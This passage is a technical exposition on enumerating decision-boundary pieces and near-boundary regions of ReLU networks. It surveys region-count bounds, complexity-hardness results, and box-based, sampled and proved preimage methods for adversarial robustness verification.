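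Testing whether one input is near the boundary is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general. The difficulty depends on how many units can switch within ε of that input, so pieces elsewhere don't make the test harder, however many there are.

### Typical networks have fewer regions, but still too many

Most research on this subject counts activation regions instead of boundary pieces. Each region contains at most one piece of a two-label boundary, so the number of regions is an upper limit on the number of pieces.

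Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights and constants are random. For a network with N hidden units and n inputs, where N is at least n, they proved that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)ⁿ / n!

T is a constant that depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly their biases cluster. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, although the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

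Along a straight line, a unit adds a border between regions only where its z crosses zero, so it can add many borders only if z crosses zero many times. Random weights seldom produce this, and gradient training doesn't seem to produce it easily either. Each unit therefore adds about one border, and the line passes through about N regions.

In experiments, a network with three layers of 32 units had close to 96 regions along lines through MNIST images. A network of the same size with two inputs started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. When Hanin and Rolnick trained such networks to memorise random labels, a task that extra regions should help with, the count changed only by a small factor. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions in Networks* (2023) also reports that the number of regions along a line stays close to the number of units throughout training.

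These measurements cover only lines and planes. Gaines and Bi counted every region of small trained networks with up to five inputs, which allows a stronger check. If all N units are in a single layer, the number of regions is the same for almost all weights:

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N. The table compares this formula with their counts for five inputs.

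| Hidden layers | Hidden units | Regions counted, on average | Formula for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 × 16 | 32 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 4 × 16 | 64 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

Depth had little effect on the number of regions, as Hanin and Rolnick would predict, but the number of inputs had a large effect. With two inputs instead of five, the networks in the last row had only 2,128 regions on average.

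The result offers little hope of a complete list for images, because the exponent in its bound on the number of regions is the number of inputs. When a network has fewer units than inputs, the bound becomes 2ᴺ, the number of possible on-off patterns for N units. A single layer of 100 units reaches this limit on MNIST images for almost all weights, with about 10³⁰ regions. A single layer of 10,000 units on CIFAR-10 images has more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ regions.

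A complete list can be out of reach even with eight inputs. Gaines and Bi abandoned their search of a network for California house prices after finding 8 million regions. The network has eight inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, so the formula gives a total of about 1.53 trillion regions, of which they had found about one in 190,000. They report that their largest searches took up to twelve hours on 32 processors. If this search took twelve hours, finishing it at the same speed would have taken about 260 years.

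That network predicts a price, so it has no decision boundary. Suppose we turned it into a classifier that predicts whether the price is above some threshold. If the boundary were a single hyperplane in general position, it would cross about 100 billion of the regions. A method that visits only the regions the boundary crosses would then do about a fifteenth of the work of visiting them all, which is still far too much.

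They also stopped at 8 million regions on a CIFAR-10 network, although they analysed only its last part, which had ten inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of Nⁿ/n! gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ regions for n = 10 inputs and N = 128 units.

Their theorem assumes that no two units share weights, so it doesn't cover convolutional networks. There is also no guarantee that T stays moderate during training. A network designed to have many regions can greatly exceed the average.

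### Listing points instead of pieces

A large collection of stored boundary points, perhaps from successful attacks, cannot replace a list of pieces. Flagging every input close to a stored point fails even when the boundary is as simple as possible.

Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10 images looks at a single colour value and changes its label at x₁ = 0.5. The list of boundary pieces has one entry. Now try to cover that piece with l∞ balls of radius 8/255 around stored points. The piece extends from 0 to 1 in each of the other 3,071 coordinates, and a ball covers at most 16/255 of each range. Comparing volumes, we need at least

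(255/16)³⁰⁷¹ ≈ 10³⁶⁹³ balls

The true minimum is a little higher, because 255/16 is 15.94 and a covering needs 16 balls along each coordinate. That makes 16³⁰⁷¹ balls, or about 10³⁶⁹⁸.

Even a larger radius leaves too many balls to list. At a radius of 0.25, where each ball spans half the range of every colour value, the number is 2³⁰⁷¹, or about 10⁹²⁴. Most of the images on this piece look like static, but a defender who covered only the realistic ones could still need too many balls. At the smaller radius, a part of the piece where just 50 colour values vary freely takes 16⁵⁰ balls, or about 10⁶⁰.

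### Finding and counting the pieces

Even counting the entries in such a list, or finding out whether there are any, is probably infeasible for ReLU networks in general. The evidence comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require.

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. For example, "can this logical formula be true?" is in NP, because an assignment of true or false to its variables that makes the formula true is such a proof. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting questions, such as how many assignments make the formula true. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in that class. Researchers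 know of no polynomial-time method for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most believe that none exists.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) applies these ideas to linear regions, the parts of input space where the score is a single affine function. It describes six definitions of the term in use. Under two of them, a linear region is an activation region. The other four depend only on the score, not on how the network computes it.

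They prove that counting linear regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. The proof starts from a known #P-hard problem. Given a set of hyperplanes through the origin, count the cells into which they divide the space. If the hyperplanes are wᵢ·x = 0, with each wᵢ pointing towards the same chosen cell, then a network with score

max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, wₖ·x)

has exactly one linear region per cell. A fast way to count regions would therefore count cells.

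The theorem is about regions, but subtracting 1 from the score extends it to boundary pieces. In any cell where at least one unit is on, the original score is 0 at the origin and grows in proportion to distance along every ray from it. It therefore reaches 1, where the new boundary lies, exactly once on each ray, so each such cell contains exactly one boundary piece. In the one remaining cell, opposite the chosen one, every unit is off and there is no boundary. The number of pieces is the number of cells minus one, so counting pieces is also #P-hard. The n-input toy classifier is the case where the hyperplanes are xᵢ = 0, with 2ⁿ cells and 2ⁿ − 1 pieces.

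Deciding whether a network has any decision boundary can be harder than deciding whether it has more than one linear region. With one hidden layer, a program can quickly decide whether there is more than one region under any of the six definitions. For the four that depend only on the score, it checks, for each hyperplane where units switch, whether the bends they cause cancel out. But Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that it is NP-hard to decide whether the score of such a network is ever positive, even if the network has no constants. Doubling the input of a network without constants doubles its score, so if the score is ever positive, it also exceeds 1 somewhere. Subtracting 1 from the score then gives a classifier that has a decision boundary exactly when the original score is positive somewhere.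 So it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer has a decision boundary.

Approximate counting is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under the four definitions based on the score and with three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to estimate the number of linear regions to within any factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1, where n is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that factor is over a million. Estimating the number of boundary pieces to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard, because it requires distinguishing zero pieces from one or more, which is the NP-hard question just described.

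| Question | Linear regions | Boundary pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer: more than one region, or any boundary? | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Two or more hidden layers: the same question | NP-hard (four definitions) | NP-hard |
| One hidden layer: exact number | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| One hidden layer: approximate number | Open | NP-hard |
| Three or more hidden layers: approximate number | NP-hard (four definitions) | NP-hard |

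Time limits counting more than memory does. A program can check each on-off pattern in turn and keep a running total of those that occur, without storing the regions it has found. But for 128 units, it would have to check 2¹²⁸ patterns.

These are all worst-case results, and the proofs use networks designed to encode other problems. Trained networks could be easier, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to count their regions, since these networks seem to have fewer. They also point out that a network's regions aren't necessarily easy to count just because there are few of them.

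### Knowing when the list is complete

Showing that a list of boundary points is complete requires an argument about the whole input space, whereas producing one unlisted boundary point is enough to show that it is incomplete.

Another construction by Stargalla and colleagues shows how hard a piece can be to find. They start with a logical formula in n variables and build a network with two hidden layers and n inputs. Each corner of the unit cube stands for one assignment of true (1) and false (0) to the variables. The network's score is zero everywhere except in small boxes around the corners that make the formula true. At each of those corners, the score rises to 1/(n + 1).

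Subtracting half of that height from the score makes the label "positive" only in a tiny pocket around each solution. If the formula has no solution, there is no boundary. With 20 variables and one solution, the box that contains the pocket fills less than 10⁻²⁶ of the cube. Random sampling would almost certainly miss it, and the gradient wouldn't help an attack find it, because the score is flat almost everywhere outside the boxes.

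Adding max(0, x₁ − 2) to the score creates a flat wall just beyond x₁ = 2, well away from the cube and easy to find. A list containing only this wall is complete only if the formula has no solution, so checking completeness is as hard as solving the formula. Stargalla and colleagues prove the equivalent result for linear regions. For any fixed K, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than K regions, under the four definitions based on the score.

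One way to check a list would be to build a second network from it and prove that the two networks always compute the same score. Stargalla and colleagues show that this comparison takes polynomial time with one hidden layer. With two or more, it is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution.

The facet-crossing search proves completeness because it stops only when every facet leads to a region it has already visited, but this requires visiting every region. Following the boundary from piece to piece takes less computation, but a search that started on the wall would never reach the pockets.

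People can also build hidden label changes into networks. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition missed 15 of the 60 hidden changes, although each problem covered only a limited part of the input space.

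## Building a partial list and stating what it covers

An incomplete list of the near-boundary set can be useful if it shows where it is incomplete. Such a list sorts inputs into those inside the set, those outside it and those still undecided. One can build it by dividing a bounded domain into boxes and testing each box, or by starting from known inputs, such as test images, and searching outward for the boundary.

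### Covering a domain with boxes

In the l∞ norm, the inputs within ε of a point form a box, which makes the tests simple. Take a box with centre c and half-side r < ε.

1. If the label is constant throughout the box of half-side ε + r around c, the original box is entirely outside the near-boundary set. A change of up to ε to any input in the original box stays within the larger one, so it can't change the label.
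2. If two labels occur in the box of half-side ε − r around c, the original box is entirely inside the set. The segment between two differently labelled points contains a boundary point p, which is at most ε − r from c. Every input in the original box is at most r from c, and therefore at most ε from p.
3. Otherwise, split the box and test the parts.

The first test needs a proof, for example from a complete verifier, while the second needs only two points with different labels, which an attack can find.

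For the toy classifier with score max(0, a) + max(0, b) − 1, both tests are easy because the score never falls when a or b rises, so its lowest and highest values in a box are at the lower-left and upper-right corners. With ε = 0.1, the box with centre (0.92, −0.5) and half-side 0.04 is undecided. The nearest part of the boundary is on a = 1. The box with the same centre and half-side 0.06 reaches only a = 0.98 and has one label, while the box with half-side 0.14 reaches a = 1.06 and has two.

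Splitting it gives four boxes of half-side 0.02. The two on the right, centred at a = 0.94, are inside the set because the smaller test box reaches a = 1.02. The two on the left, centred at a = 0.90, are still undecided. The edge of the near-boundary set runs through them at a = 0.9, so further splitting will shrink the undecided part but never remove it.

Dividing the whole square from −1 to 2 into 22,500 equal boxes of half-side 0.01 gives these results, with a score of exactly 0 counted as negative:

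| Result | Boxes | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | 1,809 | 0.72 |
| Undecided | 402 | 0.16 |
| Outside | 20,289 | 8.12 |

The area of the near-boundary set is therefore between 0.72 and 0.88, which agrees with the exact value of 0.80 found earlier.

Halving r halves the undecided area but requires four times as many equal boxes. Splitting only the undecided boxes takes less computation, because they lie along the edge of the set and their number only doubles. With n inputs, each halving multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2ⁿ⁻¹, compared with 2ⁿ for all the boxes in an equal grid, so this advantage matters less as n grows. In ten dimensions, the equal grid has 150¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²¹, boxes. Testing them at a million a second would take about 180 million years.

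A program can stop at any time and report the remaining boxes as undecided. The search that Duan and colleagues describe works this way, returning a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". Its results for fully resolved regions stay exact if the search continues later.

### Counting the inputs that give a certain output

Most published methods address a related problem, which is to find the inputs in a domain that produce a given output, such as an unsafe action by a robot. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ask how many such inputs there are, counting on a grid as fine as the computer's number format. They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class #P.

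Their exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether each box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains both, the method halves it and repeats the checks on each half. This took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. It did not finish within 24 hours for any of the networks with five or ten inputs.

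The same researchers offer a faster randomised method, CountingProVe. It cuts the domain so that about half of a sample of unsafe inputs falls on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. Each unsafe input remains after s cuts with probability 1/2ˢ, wherever the cuts are made, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average.

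To turn this estimate into a lower bound, the method reduces it by about 1.4%, a factor of 2⁻⁰·⁰². The result of a single run can still be too high with probability up to 98.6%, so the method takes the lowest result of 350 independent runs, which is too high with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the unsafe share. The paper reports at least 99% confidence in the resulting range, but two bounds that can each fail with probability 0.8% together guarantee only about 98.4%.

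For one of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the unsafe share between 0.45% and 5.01%. In a later test of the same network and safety rule, testing a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave an unsafe share of 0.75%, with a sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points at 99% confidence. Random sampling is usually the better choice if we only want to know how large a region is, but the extra work is worthwhile when we also need to know where the region is.

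### Listing boxes with statistical guarantees

That later test comes from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), which presents a listing method called ε-ProVe. The ε is the side length of the smallest box the method considers, not a perturbation radius.

ε-ProVe replaces the verifier with random samples. It draws 3,500 inputs from a box and lists the box as safe if all of them are safe, or as unsafe if all of them are unsafe. If the sample is mixed, it halves the box. Suppose less than 99.5% of a box is safe. The probability that all 3,500 samples are safe is then below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of listing any such box as safe is below 0.1%.

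| Network | Inputs | Boxes listed as safe | Share of domain listed | Share actually safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampled) | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampled) | 26.9 s |

The method missed little in these tests, but its theoretical coverage guarantee is much weaker. If the safe inputs can be divided into boxes with sides at least k times ε-ProVe's minimum, the theorem guarantees that the list covers a share ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of them, where d is the number of input dimensions. For k = 10, that is 64% in two dimensions but 0.7% in 22.

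When the permitted error is 0.5%, the theorem also requires every box to fill more than 0.5% of the domain. Otherwise, the samples could wrongly suggest that a large box is entirely unsafe when it contains a small safe one. None of the three long lists in the table meets this requirement. The ACAS Xu boxes, for example, fill 0.04% of the domain on average. The evidence for the lists' coverage is therefore the comparison with the exact or sampled share, not the theorem.

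The permitted error of 0.5% per box is a bigger problem for security than it seems, because an attacker can search for a region that random samples would rarely hit. Such a region can also be nearly as wide as the box. A smaller box with 0.5% of the original's volume has sides 59% as long in ten dimensions and 99.8% as long in 3,072.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) describes RF-ProVe, a method intended to make the list shorter. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees on them, each of which divides the domain into boxes differently. It then selects the boxes whose sampled inputs all have the desired output. If a selected box has too few samples, RF-ProVe draws about 1,400 more from it and discards the box if any of them gives a different output.

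On a task in which an aircraft joins a formation, this second round of sampling cut the share of wrong inputs in the listed boxes from 3.43% to 0.3%. For the same task, the next table compares the method with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, an earlier tool that proves every region it lists. The target was to cover 90% of the inputs that produce a chosen action.

| Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrong inputs in the regions | Time |
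|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe is faster and gives a shorter list, but its stated confidence of 99.9% applies to each box separately. With 136 boxes, the chance that at least one exceeds the permitted error could be over 10%. Using about 2,400 samples per box would reduce that chance to about 0.1%, or somewhat more if we also count the boxes that the method tested and discarded.

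### Listing regions with proofs

The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that produce it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP. It chooses more carefully which unit to split on, computes tighter bounds and skips some unnecessary work. Like PREMAP, it can prove regions with slanted sides and can split on whether a unit is on or off instead of halving an input coordinate.

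The toy classifier shows how this works. Take the square where a runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and b from −0.5 to 0.5. The first unit is always on, but the second can switch. Its output max(0, b) is at least 0 and at most 0.5b + 0.25, so

a − 1 ≤ score ≤ a + 0.5b − 0.75

The label must be positive wherever the lower bound is above zero, which proves the label for the half of the square where a is above 1. It must be negative wherever the upper bound is at most zero, which proves the label for another quarter. The bounds leave the last quarter undecided. If we split the square by whether the second unit is on, the score is a single affine function in each part and nothing remains undecided.

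We can use regions with proved labels to list inputs in the near-boundary set. With two labels, an input is in the set if it is within ε of both a positive and a negative input. If we enlarge the proved positive and negative regions by ε, any input in both enlarged regions is in the set. For example, at ε = 0.1 in l∞, the input (0.92, −0.4) is in the set because it is in the proved negative region and 0.08 from the proved positive one.

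To find inputs outside the set, we shrink each proved region by ε. A side given by w·x + b ≥ 0 becomes w·x + b ≥ ε‖w‖\*, by the formula for distance to a hyperplane. In the example, the positive region starts at a = 1.1 instead of a = 1. We must also move the sides of the square inward by 0.1, unless the regions beyond them have the same proved label.

This conversion doesn't work for boxes from ε-ProVe or RF-ProVe, because every input in a box could be close to one of the permitted errors. Those methods could instead test whether each sample is in the near-boundary set, but each test may need a verifier. At 3,500 tests per box, a list of 2,462 boxes would take about 8.6 million tests, or about 100 days at one second each.

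Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on small photographs of traffic signs in which an attacker can change every pixel in a rectangular patch. The patches ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, so at most 108 colour values could vary. The table shows how often each program could, within ten minutes, cover 90% of the ways of colouring the patch that leave the label unchanged.

| Program | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
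|---|---|---|
| ProbSpec, which splits only input coordinates | 29% | 13% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |

Splitting on units isn't always better. On a version of the aircraft formation task with a narrower domain, PREMAP2 reached only 46.5% coverage in ten minutes, and Björklund and colleagues note that splitting input coordinates may suit that task better.

PREMAP2 proves that its regions are valid but estimates their coverage by drawing random inputs and comparing how many fall in the regions with how many have the wanted output. With 2,000 samples, the confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most cases. If the run stops early, the regions found so far are still valid.

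Some programs compute upper and lower bounds on the size of a region without relying on samples to cover it. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. They sample near the safety boundary to decide where to divide the input space, then collect safe and unsafe regions and refine the rest. For instance, if the safe regions hold 90% of the probability and the unsafe ones hold 4%, the probability of a safe output is between 90% and 96%.

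### Searching outward from known inputs

All these methods need a domain with few inputs or a small part of a larger one. For photographs, the data is an obvious place to start. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) grouped nearby training inputs into clusters and kept dividing the clusters until each contained only one label. It then used a verifier to check whether the network could give a wrong label anywhere in a cluster's region. This method avoids requiring a constant label near every possible input, which is impossible at legitimate boundaries, but it leaves the space between clusters unchecked.

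Paiton and colleagues look for the boundary itself. In the experiment mentioned earlier, they took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and searched around each for 50 perpendicular directions in which a short l2 change alters the label and keeps all pixel values valid. They then drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the first few of these and used bisection to find the boundary along each. They repeated this step, including more of the 50 directions each time.

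The search isn't exact, so the distances are upper bounds. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary point within a given distance, extending the earlier counts for the first direction to the second, fifth and tenth. One network had ordinary training, and the other was trained on attacks of l2 length 0.5.

| Direction | Ordinary, within 0.1 | Ordinary, within 0.25 | Adversarial, within 0.5 | Adversarial, within 1 | Adversarial, within 2 |
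|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 | 98 | 28 | 60 | 97 |
| 2nd | 34 | 95 | 7 | 40 | 94 |
| 5th | 17 | 92 | 4 | 28 | 85 |
| 10th | 12 | 89 | 4 | 19 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, a boundary point lies within a distance of 0.25 almost as often in the tenth direction as in the first. Within 0.5, the usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10, all 100 images have a boundary point in each of the first ten directions.

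The boundary is also close in directions between these. For one image, it lay at an average distance of 0.093 along random directions in the 50-dimensional space. Spreading that distance evenly over all 3,072 colour values would change each by less than half a brightness step. Random noise still rarely changes the label, because a random direction in the full space has only about an eighth of its length in those 50 dimensions.

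Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary stays close to natural images across large, continuous subspaces. They reject the older explanations that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary. They found similar results for a second, larger architecture.

The evidence is strongest for the ordinary network. For the adversarially trained one, 28 images have a boundary point within 0.5 in the first direction, but only 7 also have one within that distance in the second. It has boundary points in many directions only at larger distances, and by about the 20th direction the changes to the image are visible to a person.

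Paiton and colleagues also excluded samples between the directions when the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range. This removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Boundary points further away are more likely to be out of range, so the remaining distances are probably too short on average.

MNIST is harder to search because most of its pixels are already at or near black or white. For more than 95% of the MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions.

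### Dangerous regions are not separate items

These results make it hard to treat each successful attack as a separate flaw to fix. As shown earlier, blocking inputs close to stored examples would require storing far too many examples, even for a part of the boundary where only 50 colour values vary.

Fifty directions can also lead to fewer than 50 separate boundary pieces. If a single flat boundary is at distance d, k perpendicular directions tilted equally towards it all reach it at distance d√k. An exact version of Paiton and colleagues' search would find a flat boundary only once, because its first direction would point straight at the boundary and no perpendicular direction would reach it. With ten labels and nine flat boundaries, an exact search would find at most nine directions, ignoring pixel limits. Finding 50 suggests that the boundary bends around the image, though an inexact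 search could also produce some of them.

The volume or probability that a list's entries cover is more informative about danger than the number of entries. The count is a poor measure, as it is for boundary pieces. In the aircraft formation test, RF-ProVe covered more of the same set with 136 boxes than ε-ProVe did with 4,929.

A better entry is a known input with a radius. If an attack finds a label change at distance u from a photograph, every input within ε − u of the photograph is in the near-boundary set. With u = 0.09 and ε = 0.5, one attack is enough to list every input in a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 0.41. But a new photograph will usually lie outside all the listed balls, so it needs its own search.

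### What to state with a partial list

Anyone who publishes a partial list should state at least the following:

- **The domain.** "All inputs in this square" and "100 correctly classified test images" are very different claims. If the shares are probabilities, the list also needs to state the distribution.
- **The norm and radius.** Changing either can move inputs into or out of the set.
- **The share undecided.** Without it, a reader may assume that everything missing from the list is safe.
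- **The confidence.** This should say whether it applies to one entry or to the whole list, and how much error each entry may contain.
- **The evidence for each entry.** An entry inside the set needs a boundary crossing that others can check, and one outside needs a proof. A box that merely passed a sampling test has neither.

For the toy classifier, the statement could read, "On the square from −1 to 2, in l∞ at radius 0.1, 8.0% of the area is proved inside the near-boundary set, 90.2% is proved outside and 1.8% is undecided." It has no confidence level because the method used no random samples. Whatever the near-boundary set's true size, the list must contain at least 8.0/(8.0 + 1.8), or about 82%, of it.

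A search outward from test images can't support a statement like that. It can give the number of images tested and a checkable boundary crossing for each, but not the share of the input space it missed. Even around a tested image, we can draw only statistical conclusions about the directions not tried. If all 100 random directions reached the boundary within ε, we could say with 95% confidence only that at least 97% of directions do.

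Sampled shares also become less reliable when some inputs matter much more than others. PREMAP2 can give samples different weights to represent a non-uniform distribution. In a test on predicting people's incomes, the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 4% to 7% of the actual size, so 2,000 samples give about as much information as 76 to 138 equally weighted ones.

How much a missed region or a wrong entry matters depends on how the list is used. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampled list to train a network that marks the states from which a control system can stay safe. The method draws states from the listed regions, checks each one and trains only on real violations, so a wrong entry only wastes some samples. A missed region is worse because the training may leave its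 violations uncorrected, but a complete verifier still checks the finished network. If a deployed classifier instead used such a list to choose which inputs to refuse, a wrong entry would block harmless inputs and a missed region would let attacks through.
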